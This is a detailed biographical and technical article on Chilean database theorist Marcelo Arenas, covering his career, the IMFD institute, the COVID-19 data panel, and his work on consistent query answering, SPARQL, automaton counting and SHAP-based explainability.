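# Marcelo Arenas, database theorist and researcher in explainable AI

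## Education, academic posts, the data institute and honours

Marcelo Arenas is a Chilean computer scientist who studies database theory, which concerns what a question about stored data means and how much computation it takes to answer. He is a professor at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (PUC) in Santiago. From 2018 to 2023 he directed the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD), where computer scientists work with statisticians and social scientists. Since about 2021 he has applied methods from database theory to explainable AI, the study of how to give reasons for the decisions of machine-learning models.

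Database theory and explainable AI address similar problems. A model that accepts or rejects loan applications is, like a database, too large for anyone to read through, yet people have precise questions about it. They may ask whether the bank would have accepted an applicant if their income had been higher, or whether a postcode alone can decide a case. Database theorists have spent half a century designing languages for such questions and proving which ones a computer can answer quickly. Arenas brought that experience, much of it dating from his student years, to explainable AI.

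### Santiago, and a course in logic

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Arenas earned four qualifications from PUC: a degree in mathematics in October 1997, one in engineering science in March 1998, and in July 1998 both the professional title of industrial engineer, specialising in computers, and a master's in computer science. His master's thesis, written in Spanish, already dealt with how databases change and whether they stay consistent.

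In *Mid-Career Reflections*, a 2024 essay for mid-career researchers, Arenas recalls that he nearly left computer science as an undergraduate. He had decided to switch to mathematics because he thought computer science was only programming. Then he took a course called Logic for Computer Science, where he first saw a proof that a problem was undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it. He found it "mind-blowing" that anyone could define an algorithm as a mathematical object and then prove such a result. He later taught the course six times at PUC.

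Nearly all his research uses the ideas of that course and its neighbours, beginning with the query. A query is a question to a database in a formal language, and the user states what to retrieve without saying how to find it. Pérez, Arenas and Gutierrez (2006), presenting *Semantics and Complexity of SPARQL*, began with a small one: for anything that has both a name and an e-mail address, return the name and the address. (SPARQL is the standard query language for data published on the web in machine-readable form.) The same query in logical notation is

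∃x (name(x, n) ∧ email(x, e)),

which reads "there is an x that has name n and e-mail address e". Every pair of n and e that makes the formula true is an answer. The notation belongs to first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there exists", on which most database query languages rest. With "not", a user can ask for the people who have no e-mail address; with "for every", for the departments where everybody has one.

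Reasoning about queries, rather than running them, quickly leads to undecidable problems. No algorithm can determine, for every first-order query, whether there is a database on which the query would return an answer. There is always an algorithm for running such a query on a given database, so the remaining question is how much time and memory it needs.

An algorithm is usually considered fast enough if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. For an input of size 100, the square is 10,000, while 2 to the power of 100 is about 10 to the power of 30, more steps than any machine will finish. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently, though perhaps not find efficiently. A standard example is colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring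 countries match. A finished map is quick to check, but finding a valid colouring may mean trying an enormous number of them. Theorists take a proof that a problem is at least as hard as everything in NP as strong evidence that it has no fast algorithm.

This measure needs refining for databases. The e-mail query has three variables, x, n and e. A naive program could try every combination of values from a database with m items, which is m³ combinations, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. That is inefficient but still polynomial. If the query can grow too, the exponent grows with it, and the running time grows exponentially. In practice queries are short and databases are huge, so theorists often hold the query fixed and measure how the running time grows with the data alone, which they call data complexity. A query language can seem impractical when both grow but manageable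 when only the data does, and a good deal of database theory is about finding out which languages are like this.

From August 1998 to August 2000, Arenas held a full-time junior teaching post at PUC, where he mostly taught programming. He made short research visits to Marseille and Berlin early in 1999. That year he also published one of his best-known papers, written with Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki, on how to query a database whose data violate its integrity constraints.

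### Toronto

Arenas then moved to the University of Toronto for his doctorate. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Design Principles for XML Data* (2005), he writes that he applied there because of Alberto Mendelzon, a database researcher who joined his thesis committee and died before the work was finished. He thanks Leonid Libkin as his supervisor, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Leonid Libkin* also lists Arenas as a student. Libkin was new to the faculty, and Arenas was his first doctoral student. Arenas writes that he could drop by Libkin's office and talk for hours.

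Libkin required each of his doctoral students to write a paper with other doctoral students and without him, as proof of independence. Arenas met this requirement with a paper he wrote with his office mate for SIGMOD, one of the main database conferences. This is presumably the 2003 paper on sharing data between independent databases, by Anastasios Kementsietsidis, Arenas and Renée Miller. Arenas still recommends the idea but does not impose it on his own students.

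The thesis extended the theory of good database design from tables to XML. Relational databases store information in tables, and since the 1970s designers have used "normal forms", conditions on the tables that prevent the same fact from being stored twice and then updated in only one place. XML, by then the common format for exchanging data on the web, arranges information in trees, and it was much less clear what made a good XML design. Arenas used information theory to measure how much information each element of a database carries, given the rules the data must obey. He showed that this measure justifies the familiar normal forms for tables, then defined a normal form for XML that meets the same standard. He also proved an impossibility result, the kind that had kept him in computing, about XML designs whose rules contradict each other so that no document can satisfy them. No algorithm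 can detect every such design once rules may apply within parts of a document, such as a rule that province names be unique within each country. The external examiner was Moshe Vardi, who had introduced the notion of data complexity in 1982.

### A career without tenure

Arenas returned to PUC as an assistant professor in 2005, and became an associate professor in 2009 and a full professor in 2017. The ranks resemble those in North America, but Arenas explains that the senior ones are less secure because Chile has no tenure. The university evaluates professors in the same way throughout their careers and can dismiss even a full professor. Promotion to associate professor brings some stability, since there is no longer a deadline for the next promotion. He envies colleagues abroad, whose tenure assures them that they can pursue ambitious goals.

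Chilean researchers below the rank of associate professor mostly have personal grants for a small team. Arenas's grants from the national fund FONDECYT between 2005 and 2022 were worth 31,000 to 100,000 US dollars each. This setting shaped the advice on money in his essay, where he suggests that researchers ask themselves what they would do with 10 million dollars. He admits that his own answer once amounted to hiring more people to continue the current work, an answer he calls unsatisfactory.

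From December 2013 to February 2018, Arenas directed the Center for Semantic Web Research, which had a budget of 1.5 million dollars. The Semantic Web is the effort to publish data online in a form that programs can query. As an invited expert of the World Wide Web Consortium from 2009 to 2012, he co-wrote its recommended standard for translating relational tables into Semantic Web data. Between 2015 and 2018 he led a task force from industry and academia on languages for querying graphs, which are data in the form of networks.

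He spent the academic year 2012–13 at the University of Oxford. In the autumn of 2023 he was a visiting scientist at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science at Berkeley. By then he was working on explainability as well as databases, and he lectured at Berkeley that autumn on both sampling in query evaluation and a logical approach to interpreting models. He stayed in the city until July 2024 as a visiting researcher at the company RelationalAI.

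### The Millennium Institute

IMFD began work in June 2018 with money from the Millennium Science Initiative of Chile's national research agency. Arenas, who directed the institute, and his long-standing collaborator Pablo Barceló wrote in *Chile's New Interdisciplinary Institute for Foundational Research on Data* (2020) that PUC and the Universidad de Chile lead it and five other Chilean universities take part. At the time it had 36 researchers, seven postdoctoral fellows and more than 100 students, from databases, machine learning, statistics, political science and communication studies.

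The mix was meant to change how the work was done, as one early project illustrates. Researchers conducted in-depth interviews in the Quintero bay area, one of Chile's "sacrifice zones", where mostly poor communities live beside heavily polluting industry. They asked why public policy had failed to address known problems, and combined the interviews with a large database of Chilean news about the area. Arenas and Barceló report "many lessons" about joining the two kinds of evidence, but this falls short of a finding.

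Explainable AI was one of the institute's five long-term projects from early on. In 2020 Arenas and Barceló wrote that this project covered systems that answer questions about images and explain their answers, visual displays of explanations, and studies of polarisation on social media. They did not mention the logical approach that Arenas later took; his first papers on it date from 2021.

Arenas directed the institute from June 2018 to May 2023, with a budget of 6 million dollars for the five years. He has since been a principal investigator for its second term, which runs to June 2028 with another 6 million dollars. PUC still presents him as the current director in its profile *Marcelo Alejandro Arenas* and on its page *Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data*, but his own curriculum vitae is more reliable on this point. It lists him as "former director" and is recent enough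 to include papers for conferences in 2026.

### Advice to government: AI policy and the COVID-19 data panel

From August 2019 to June 2021, Arenas sat on the government committee that worked on Chile's National Artificial Intelligence Policy. Midway through that term, he took on a second, much less happy advisory role because of the pandemic.

In March 2020 the science minister, Andrés Couve, convened a data panel, the Mesa de Datos COVID-19. According to the science ministry's minutes (MinCiencia, *Acta 25 de Marzo*, 2020), the panel was to organise public data on the epidemic and make them available for prediction, research and clinical analysis. Arenas attended for IMFD with Martín Ugarte, one of his former doctoral students. He described the plan later that year in an interview with Olmedo and Martínez (*Entrevista a Marcelo Arenas*, 2020). Two health ministry departments would supply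 the data, and IMFD would build a platform to clean, structure and anonymise them, then publish them. Anyone could use the published data, and several groups of mathematical modellers would use them to forecast the epidemic.

IMFD built a system and offered it to the health ministry on 7 April, according to Submesa de Datos COVID-19's *Informe 1 Submesa Datos COVID19* (2020). Six days later it offered the system again, "if necessary", according to MinCiencia's *Acta 13 de Abril* (2020). In those weeks the two ministries mainly published counts, with daily totals for the country and its regions and figures every two or three days for the comunas, Chile's municipalities.

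Arenas wanted anonymous records for individual patients because they would show when each patient's symptoms began. Doctors must report this date by law, and the national system Epivigila stores it with, as he remembered it, more than 170 variables per patient. Without the date, modellers cannot tell when a person became infectious. With it, they can also compute how long each comuna takes to get from first symptoms to a test result, and so see where the health service has collapsed, which they cannot see from totals. He gave the example of San Ramón, a comuna in central Santiago that reported no cases throughout March while cases mounted in the comunas around it. He thought this could only mean that cases there were going undetected.

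He granted that a patient's full travel history could identify the person, but was confident that one can show the important dates are safe to publish. This seems a little hasty, because in a small comuna with a handful of patients, a neighbour might be able to identify someone from an age and a date of first symptoms. Whether the dates are safe depends on what else is published with them.

According to Arenas, IMFD left the panel because it never got access to the data, and without them it could not contribute to the discussions or decisions. He and Ugarte still attended the meeting on 22 April, according to MinCiencia's *Acta 22 de Abril* (2020). MinCiencia's *Acta 7 de Mayo* (2020) lists nobody from the institute as present, so IMFD probably withdrew between the two meetings. That August, Arenas gave a conference talk on data management in the pandemic, subtitled "an opportunity, some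 barriers and a failure".

He did not blame only the health ministry, and he praised its technical staff and the science ministry. He told Olmedo and Martínez that scientists were partly at fault because they had imagined they could walk into a ministry and solve its problems, when handling data is as much a social process as a technical one. Chile had risen to seventh in the world by number of cases, with roughly the sixtieth largest population. He thought this indefensible but acknowledged that better data might not have changed the result. Case counts also depend on testing, so the ranking is weak evidence either way.

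Arenas argued for data that outsiders can audit. Reporters kept asking the health minister how his ministry counted deaths, because nobody understood the method. If a ministry publishes its disaggregated data and the steps it uses to calculate the death toll, Arenas said, anyone can repeat the calculation. People may still dispute the method, but they know what it is and that the ministry applied it correctly. He cited the good data published by Mexico and Colombia to counter the excuse that only rich countries have the infrastructure. Arenas and Barceló also made auditable data part of IMFD's agenda, with different degrees of access to balance transparency against privacy.

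### Honours

The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest scientific society in computing, made Arenas a Fellow in its 2024 class. ACM (2025) announced the 55 new Fellows on 22 January 2025 and cited Arenas for "contributions to the foundations of data management", without mentioning his work on explainable AI.

His thesis was one of two runners-up for the 2006 dissertation award of SIGMOD, ACM's special interest group on data management. He lists this as an honourable mention for the Jim Gray award, although the prize only took that name in 2008, according to SIGMOD Record. In 2016 the Semantic Web Science Association gave its Ten-Year Award to the SPARQL paper he had written with Jorge Pérez and Claudio Gutierrez. The award goes to the most influential paper from the association's conference ten years earlier, as Linköping University explains in *2019 Highlights*.

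Arenas also counts nine paper awards:

| Year | Conference | Paper | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Principles of Database Systems (PODS) | An Information-Theoretic Approach to Normal Forms for Relational and XML Data | Libkin |
| 2005 | PODS | XML Data Exchange: Consistency and Query Answering | Libkin |
| 2006 | International Semantic Web Conference | Semantics and Complexity of SPARQL | Pérez, Gutierrez |
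| 2010 | International Conference on Database Theory | Composition with Target Constraints | Fagin, Nash |
| 2011 | Extended Semantic Web Conference | Semantics and Optimization of the SPARQL 1.1 Federation Extension | Buil-Aranda, Corcho |
| 2011 | PODS | Data Exchange beyond Complete Data | Pérez, Reutter |
| 2012 | World Wide Web Conference | Counting beyond a Yottabyte | Conca, Pérez |
| 2014 | International Semantic Web Conference | OBDA: Query Rewriting or Materialization? In Practice, Both! | Sequeda, Miranker |
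| 2019 | PODS | Efficient Logspace Classes for Enumeration, Counting, and Uniform Generation | Croquevielle, Jayaram, Riveros |

Eight of these are best paper awards. The 2014 award is for best student paper. The paper's first author, Juan Sequeda, defended his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin that September, with Arenas as an external examiner.

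## What a database query means and how hard it is to answer

That table leaves out one of Arenas's best-known papers, *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*. In it, Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999) asked what a user can still learn from a database whose data violate its rules. The paper opened a field of research. Twenty years later, PODS, the conference that had published it, included it in Gems of PODS, a series of talks on highly influential results. Bertossi gave the talk.

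### Consistent answers

Databases break their rules for ordinary reasons. A company merges two payroll systems that disagree, or inherits old data that nobody has permission to correct. Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki, in *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases*, use the following table, whose one rule is that each employee has a single salary:

| Employee | Salary |
|---|---|
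| P. Jones | 3000 |
| M. Stone | 7000 |
| V. Smith | 5000 |
| V. Smith | 8000 |

A repair is a database that obeys the rules and differs from the original only by inserted or deleted rows, where no smaller part of those changes would have been enough. This table has two repairs, each keeping one of Smith's salaries. Deleting both Smith rows would also satisfy the rule, but the result is not a repair because deleting one is enough. A consistent answer is one that the query returns in every repair.

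| Query | If Smith earns 5000 | If Smith earns 8000 | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Jones earn? | 3000 | 3000 | 3000 |
| What does Smith earn? | 5000 | 8000 | none |
| Does Smith earn more than 4000? | yes | yes | yes |
| Who earns more than 6000? | Stone | Smith, Stone | Stone |

A cautious clerk who removed both Smith rows would lose the third answer, although the data support it.

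Consistent answers depend on what counts as a repair. The company may employ two people called V. Smith, in which case the right correction is to tell them apart, giving four employees instead of the three in each repair above. Wijsen discusses a similar case with suppliers in *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases*. He observes that nearly all definitions of minimal change ignore what the data mean, and suggests that designers should be able to state which repairs are legitimate, just as they state which databases are legitimate.

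Going through the repairs one by one is hopeless. Fifty employees with two salaries each already give 2⁵⁰ repairs, about a quadrillion. The 1999 paper instead rewrites the query so that an ordinary run on the faulty table returns only consistent answers. A request for everyone's salary becomes

Salary(x, y) ∧ ∀z (¬Salary(x, z) ∨ y = z),

which reads "x has salary y, and every salary recorded for x equals y". It returns Jones and Stone. The method does not cover every query, however. It fails on the question of whether Smith has any salary at all, though the answer is yes in both repairs. Arenas and colleagues later handled such queries with logic programs whose solutions are the repairs, at a potentially much higher cost in computation.

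Researchers took nearly two decades to establish when queries can be answered without that much computation. The main results concern primary keys, which are columns that must identify each row uniquely, as the name should in the salary table. They cover yes/no queries that are built from "and" and "there exists" and use each table once. *Consistent Query Answering for Primary Keys in Logspace* (Koutris and Wijsen, 2018) completed the classification of these queries by data complexity. Some can be rewritten into first-order logic, so a standard database system can answer them. Others need a stronger language but can still be answered in polynomial time. The rest are coNP-complete, so a fast algorithm for them is as unlikely as one for the hardest problems in NP. For a problem in coNP, a computer can quickly check a "no" answer, here by looking at one repair in which the query fails. An algorithm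 can tell which of the three cases applies to a given query.

Adding a single column to a table can move a query from polynomial time to coNP-complete, as a pair of queries in Wijsen shows. Suppose one table gives the department where each employee works, and another gives the head of each department. It takes polynomial time to decide whether, in every repair, some employee heads the department where they work. If the first table instead gives a department for each employee and year, it is coNP-complete to decide whether, in every repair, somebody has at some time worked in the department they head. The key of the first table is now employee and year, but the table of heads gives only the employee, so it no longer refers to a full key. Koutris and Wijsen proved that queries are tractable when all their links between tables refer to full keys. They regard these as by far the most common links,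 which counts against the widespread belief that consistent answers take too much computation to be practical.

These results hold the query fixed. *Getting to the Root* (Hannula 2026) lets the query grow, starting with chains such as employee to department to building to city. The standard rewriting of a chain of k links, evaluated naively, takes time proportional to nᵏ on a database of size n. A program can instead work backwards from the end of the chain. If either of an employee's two recorded departments has no building, some repair will keep that department, so the program discards the employee. If any employee remains, the answer is yes. This procedure takes time proportional to n.

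More generally, Hannula proved that a polynomial-time method exists for queries that have a first-order rewriting if every key is a single column and a bounded number of the query's variables determine all the others through the keys. In a chain, for example, the employee determines all the other variables. Without the bound, the problem is harder than NP under the usual assumptions. With two-column keys, it is coNP-hard even when the bound is zero. For queries that use the same table twice, Wijsen could report only a conjecture in 2019, but Hannula lists a later classification for such queries with two conditions.

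Researchers in knowledge representation have since extended repairs to knowledge bases, which combine data with general rules for drawing conclusions (Bienvenu, 2024, *Repair-Based Semantics for Querying Inconsistent Data*). Arenas used a related idea in data exchange, which translates data from one organisation's structure into another's. The translation rules usually allow many results, so an answer is certain only if it holds in all of them. Arenas has co-written two books on data exchange.

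### Good design

Many inconsistencies arise from redundancy, which normal forms are meant to prevent. *A Normal Form for XML Documents* (Arenas and Libkin, 2004) gives an example from DBLP, the main bibliography of computer science. Its XML format had an "issue" for each time a conference met and listed the papers inside that issue. Each paper stored its year of publication, although all papers in an issue must have the same year, so an issue with 50 papers stored the year 50 times. The remedy is to store the year once, as an attribute of the issue.

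For tables, the standard condition against such repetition is Boyce–Codd normal form (BCNF), which requires that whenever some columns determine another column, they determine the entire row. Arenas and Libkin's XML normal form, XNF, adapts this to trees by requiring that whatever determines an attribute's value also determines the element that holds the attribute. The original DBLP design violates XNF because it stores the year with each paper, and the issue determines the year but not the paper. Moving the year to the issue satisfies the condition. Arenas and Libkin also gave an algorithm that converts any XML design into XNF without losing information.

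Arenas and Libkin still had to show that XNF was the right condition. Designers usually justified BCNF by the update errors it prevents, but XML had no standard language for updates. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Normal Forms for Relational and XML Data*, they therefore looked for a test that uses only the data and the rules. Their first version erases one value and measures how much someone would learn by getting it back, using entropy, Σ pᵢ log(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible value. Entropy is zero if the remaining data already determine the value, and log k if k values are equally likely. They proved that a design for tables is in BCNF exactly when no value in any permitted database has zero entropy.

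This version does not distinguish a little redundancy from a lot, since a year stored twice and a year stored 50 times both score zero. The refined measure also erases each of the other values with probability one half. It averages the entropy over all possible sets of erased values, divides by log k, and takes the limit as k grows. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a design is good if every value in every permitted database scores 1.

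In an issue with two papers, each paper's year can be inferred from the other's unless that year has been erased too, which happens half the time, so each year scores 1/2. With three papers, both of the other years must be missing, so the score falls to 1/4. A year stored only once, on the issue, scores 1. For rules of the kind in this example, where some values determine others, Arenas and Libkin proved that the good XML designs are exactly those in XNF. This agreement is good evidence for the definition because the measure is not based on keys or normal forms.

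### Querying the web of data

SPARQL was still a draft when Pérez, Arenas and Gutierrez analysed it in 2006. The data it queries consist of three-part statements such as "Ana, e-mail, ana@uc.cl". Such data are often incomplete, so SPARQL has an OPTIONAL operator, which adds information where it exists. If a user asks for everybody's name and, optionally, their e-mail address, the answer still includes people without an address.

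The 2006 paper defined this precisely. An answer assigns values to some of the query's variables, and two answers are compatible if they agree on every variable they share. To evaluate "P optional Q", one combines each answer to P with every compatible answer to Q, and keeps unchanged any answer to P that has no compatible partner. In symbols, if Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the two sets of answers, the result is

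(Ω₁ ⋈ Ω₂) ∪ (Ω₁ ∖ Ω₂).

The definition has surprising consequences when one optional part contains another. For example, a query might look for a person x named Ana, with an optional part that looks for a person y named Ben and, nested inside that, an optional phone number for x. Suppose Ana has no phone and Carla does. The whole optional part is evaluated on its own, so it matches Ben and Carla's phone, which makes x Carla. This conflicts with x being Ana, so the final answer contains Ana without Ben. If Carla had no phone, the answer would include Ben. A program that read the query from left to right would return Ben in both cases, so without a formal definition two systems could reasonably disagree. The standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted in 2008 defines the operators by an algebra of the same kind.

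The paper also analyzed how hard it is to check whether a proposed answer is correct. For queries that use only "and" and filters, the time is proportional to the size of the query multiplied by the size of the data. Adding "or" makes the problem NP-complete. With OPTIONAL, it becomes PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP.

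Answering these queries is hard because a program can leave Ana's answer unchanged only after establishing that no compatible partner exists. If the optional part has an optional part of its own, that check requires another check of the same kind, and so on. Deep nesting produces the same alternation of "there is" and "for every" as asking whether a chess player has a move such that, for every reply, there is another good move. For a fixed query, the running time stays polynomial. In the 2009 journal version, the three researchers also showed that the complexity drops to coNP-complete if every variable that occurs both inside an optional part and elsewhere in the query also occurs in the part to which the option is attached. The query about Ana and Ben doesn't meet this condition.

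The next version of SPARQL introduced a problem that affected even short queries. It added property paths, which let a user follow a link any number of times, for example to find everyone Ana can reach through a chain of acquaintances. The W3C draft required a system to return a person once for every route that did not visit anybody twice. Among 13 people who all know one another, there are 108,505,112 such routes from one person to another, and among 20 there are about 17 quadrillion.

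In 2012, Arenas, Conca and Pérez found that existing systems performed badly even on very simple data. They then proved that the draft was at fault, because any system that followed it would have to solve an intractable counting problem. Nested repetition made the counts grow even faster, which explains the "yottabyte" (10²⁴ bytes) in the paper's title. The full title also warned that property paths would "prevent adoption of the standard". The researchers proposed checking only whether a route exists, which takes polynomial time. Katja Losemann and Wim Martens also published hardness results for the draft that year. The W3C working group changed the rule, and under the 2013 standard a path of arbitrary length returns each pair of endpoints once, however many routes connect them.

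Arenas went on to work on query languages for graph data in general. He co-wrote a survey of their foundations in 2017 and the proposal for the language G-CORE in 2018. G-CORE queries return graphs that further queries can use.

### Counting answers

Sometimes a user wants to know how many answers a query has. Arenas, Luis Alberto Croquevielle, Rajesh Jayaram and Cristian Riveros studied this problem using automata, which can describe, for example, the paths in a graph that match a pattern.

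A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states. It reads a word one symbol at a time, each time following an arrow labelled with that symbol to the next state. Several arrows with the same label may leave a state, so one word can allow many runs. The automaton accepts the word if at least one run ends in an accepting state.

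An NFA can accept the strings of 0s and 1s that contain "11" by guessing where the pair begins. It accepts three strings of length three: 011, 110 and 111. But it has four accepting runs, because 111 contains the pair twice. Runs are easy to count by adding up the number of ways to reach each state after each symbol, but strings are hard to count because several runs can accept the same string. Converting the NFA into a deterministic automaton leaves one run per string, but if the NFA has m states, the deterministic automaton may need 2ᵐ states. Counting the strings exactly is as hard as counting the valid three-colourings of a map, and theorists do not expect a polynomial-time algorithm for either.

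For approximate counting, the best method since 1995 had been faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. In 2019 Arenas and his co-authors gave the first polynomial-time algorithm, a fully polynomial-time randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS). The user chooses an error ε, such as 5 per cent, and the estimate is within that error of the true number with probability at least 3/4. Repeating the procedure and taking the median can make the probability of failure as small as the user wants. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, the length of the words and 1/ε.

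The algorithm proceeds one symbol at a time. For each state, it keeps an estimate of how many words lead there and a random sample of those words. When two groups of words arrive at the same state, it avoids counting their common words twice by checking what fraction of the second group's sample also belongs to the first group. This is easy because testing a single word is fast. If the groups have about 1,000 and 800 words, and a quarter of the second sample is also in the first group, the combined estimate is 1,000 + 600. The hard part of the proof is showing that the errors stay small over many steps and that the algorithm can keep drawing samples close enough to uniform.

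In 2021 the same four researchers extended the method to database queries whose conditions are connected in a nearly tree-like way. They showed that an algorithm can approximately count the answers to these queries in polynomial time, although exact counting is intractable for them too.

The 2019 algorithm was a theoretical breakthrough but too slow to use in practice. Its time bound grows with the 17th power of both the number of states and the word length. For an automaton with ten states and binary words of length ten, the bound is 10³⁴ steps before accounting for the error, although there are only 1,024 such words. Kuldeep Meel, Sourav Chakraborty and Umang Mathur reduced this figure to about 10¹² in 2024, and Alexis de Colnet and Meel reduced it to about 10⁵ in 2025. The 2025 bound grows with the cube of the number of states and the square of the word length, apart from logarithmic factors.

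Arenas has since worked on the related problem of queries that return too many answers for anyone to read. A user searching for a used car may prefer ten very different offers to ten nearly identical ones, but choosing the most varied set is intractable for many measures of difference. At PODS 2025, Arenas, Timo Merkl, Reinhard Pichler and Riveros presented efficient algorithms for measures of difference that have a tree-like structure, where, for example, two cars of different makes always differ more than two models of the same make. The same four wrote a PODS 2026 paper on measuring variety by volume. Arenas lists two other database papers for 2026, one on exploratory querying and one, with Libkin and Martens, on a language for property graphs, which are networks whose nodes and links carry their own data.

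## How he came to explainable AI

Arenas took up explainable AI mostly with existing collaborators, and he continued to work on database theory. In 2020, Pablo Barceló, Mikaël Monet, Jorge Pérez and Bernardo Subercaseaux published *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. Arenas was not an author, but he had written two books with Barceló and supervised Pérez's doctorate. That year, Arenas, Barceló and Monet also published a paper on counting problems over incomplete databases.

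People often say that decision trees, which check one feature at a time until they reach a verdict, are easier to interpret than neural networks. The four researchers tested this idea by comparing how much computation it takes to find an explanation. Subercaseaux reports in a later essay, *Complicaciones y complejidades de convivir con decisiones tomadas por modelos de IA*, that explanations are easier to compute for decision trees and linear models than for neural networks. But some are intractable even for decision trees, such as the smallest set of facts about an applicant that is enough to settle the verdict. He also writes that this approach assumes people want formally defined explanations and that complexity theory predicts what computers can do in practice. The second assumption is shakier, because programs often solve ordinary cases of problems that are intractable in the worst case.

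Arenas lists his first papers on the subject under 2021. He wrote one, about a popular way of scoring features, with Barceló, Monet and Leopoldo Bertossi, his co-author on consistent answers. The other, with Barceló, Pérez, Subercaseaux and Daniel Baez, proposed FOIL, a logical language for asking questions about classifiers. Papers on decision trees and linear models followed, and in June 2024 he gave a keynote on explainability at PODS, held that year in Santiago. Two of his master's students have since written theses on query languages for explanation: Diego Bustamante in 2024 and José Thomas Caraball, now his doctoral student, in 2025.

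The paper for that keynote, Arenas's *A Data Management Approach to Explainable AI* (2024), gives general reasons for working on the subject, not personal ones, so what follows about his own is inference. The names and dates suggest that his colleagues drew him in, though publication years do not show who had the idea first. The problems also suited him, since the scores in his first paper on the subject depend on counting and he had just spent years on approximate counting. His place on the government's AI policy committee at the time may also have played a part.

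### What he tells the public

In 2025 Arenas gave an introductory talk in Spanish, *La Inteligencia Artificial y el Desafío de su Explicación* ("Artificial intelligence and the challenge of explaining it"). According to his slides, a person normally designs an algorithm and a computer runs it, but in machine learning the computer also designs the algorithm. It does this from examples, using a learning algorithm that a person wrote.

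In one of his illustrations, a program learns to value houses in UF, Chile's inflation-adjusted unit of account. It begins by valuing every house at 600 UF. The first example is a house of ten square metres worth 1,000 UF, so the learning algorithm corrects the 400 UF error by adding 40 UF per square metre. The program then values a house of 20 square metres at 1,400 UF. That house is also worth 1,000 UF, so the algorithm has to adjust the numbers again.

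In this example, a person chose which features of a house to use. In what Arenas calls end-to-end learning, the person sets only the number of features and the computer finds them. The slides give the example of a program that classifies moles as benign or malignant more accurately than a dermatologist. Because nobody chose the features such a program uses, someone has to work out what they are.

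One of Arenas's examples of what can go wrong is a set of chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19 in which the infected patients were adults and the others were children. He asks what the algorithm learned. The obvious suspicion is that it learned to tell adults from children. If so, a good explanation would reveal it. Explanations would also help with hiring software that judges from a 30-second video whether someone will be a good worker. There he objects to automated discrimination and to decisions made without clear grounds.

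Explanations would do less for the other cases. Arenas mentions a system that predicts which students may drop out. Universities used it to press students to leave before a deadline, so that the universities' statistics would improve. The harm came from how the universities used the predictions, and it would have been the same if everyone had understood them. He also cites a criminal-risk tool, trained on 1.5 million cases, that may overestimate risk in some regions. The most direct check would be to compare its predictions with what happened in each region.

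### Dividing a verdict among the features

In his first explainability paper, Arenas worked with SHAP scores, which divide a model's output on one input among the input's features. These scores use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members.

Suppose a bank's model uses four yes/no features of a loan applicant: sufficient income (I), a good credit history (H), low debt (D) and collateral (C). It approves the loan if the applicant has I and C, or has H, D and at least one of I and C. The model approves six of the 16 possible applicants. An applicant who has all four features gets the loan and wants to know how much each one contributed.

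Let φ(S) be the chance of approval for someone who matches this applicant on the features in the set S and is otherwise random. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, φ is 3/8 when S is empty. With n features in total, forming the set X, the SHAP score of a feature x is

SHAP(x) = Σ over S ⊆ X∖{x} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ φ(S ∪ {x}) − φ(S) ].

In other words, one reveals the applicant's features in a random order, and the score of x is the average change in the chance of approval at the moment x appears. For income there are eight cases:

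| Features already known | Chance before | Chance after adding I | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| H | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| D | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| C | 5/8 | 1 | 3/8 | 1/12 |
| H, D | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| H, C | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| D, C | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| H, D, C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives income a score of 6/96 + 7/96 + 6/96 + 0 = 19/96. Collateral plays the same role in the model as income, so it also scores 19/96. Credit history and low debt score 11/96 each. The four scores add up to 5/8, the difference between this applicant's certain approval and the average chance of 3/8.

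With 30 features, the same table would have more than 500 million rows, and some of its entries would be averages over hundreds of millions of inputs. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) showed how to avoid this work for a large class of models. A short version appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2021. The full version, published in a journal in 2023, added the results on approximation and ranking and extended the method to features with more than two values.

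### Which models allow exact scores

The models in question are Boolean circuits, which combine features through "and", "or" and "not" gates until one gate gives the verdict. A circuit is decomposable if the inputs to each "and" gate depend on separate features. It is deterministic if two inputs to the same "or" gate can never be true at once. The loan model as stated above,

(I ∧ C) ∨ (H ∧ D ∧ (I ∨ C)),

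is decomposable but not deterministic, since an applicant with all four features satisfies both sides of the main "or". An equivalent circuit has both properties:

(I ∧ C) ∨ (H ∧ D ∧ ((I ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬I ∧ C))).

In this version one can multiply probabilities at every "and" and add them at every "or". The left side has probability 1/4 and the right side has probability 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8. Their sum, 3/8, is the correct chance of approval. The same steps on the first version give 1/2, because they count some applicants more than once.

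The second idea in the algorithm is that the weight of a set S depends only on its size. The algorithm therefore needs only the total of φ over all sets of each size, not a separate value for every set, and it computes these totals gate by gate. For a feature the applicant has, such as I, the totals are 1/2 for size zero and 1 for size one. For I ∧ C they are 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 for size zero, 1/2 · 1 + 1 · 1/2 = 1 for size one, and 1 · 1 = 1 for size two. The number of arithmetic steps is proportional to the size of the circuit times the square of the number of features.

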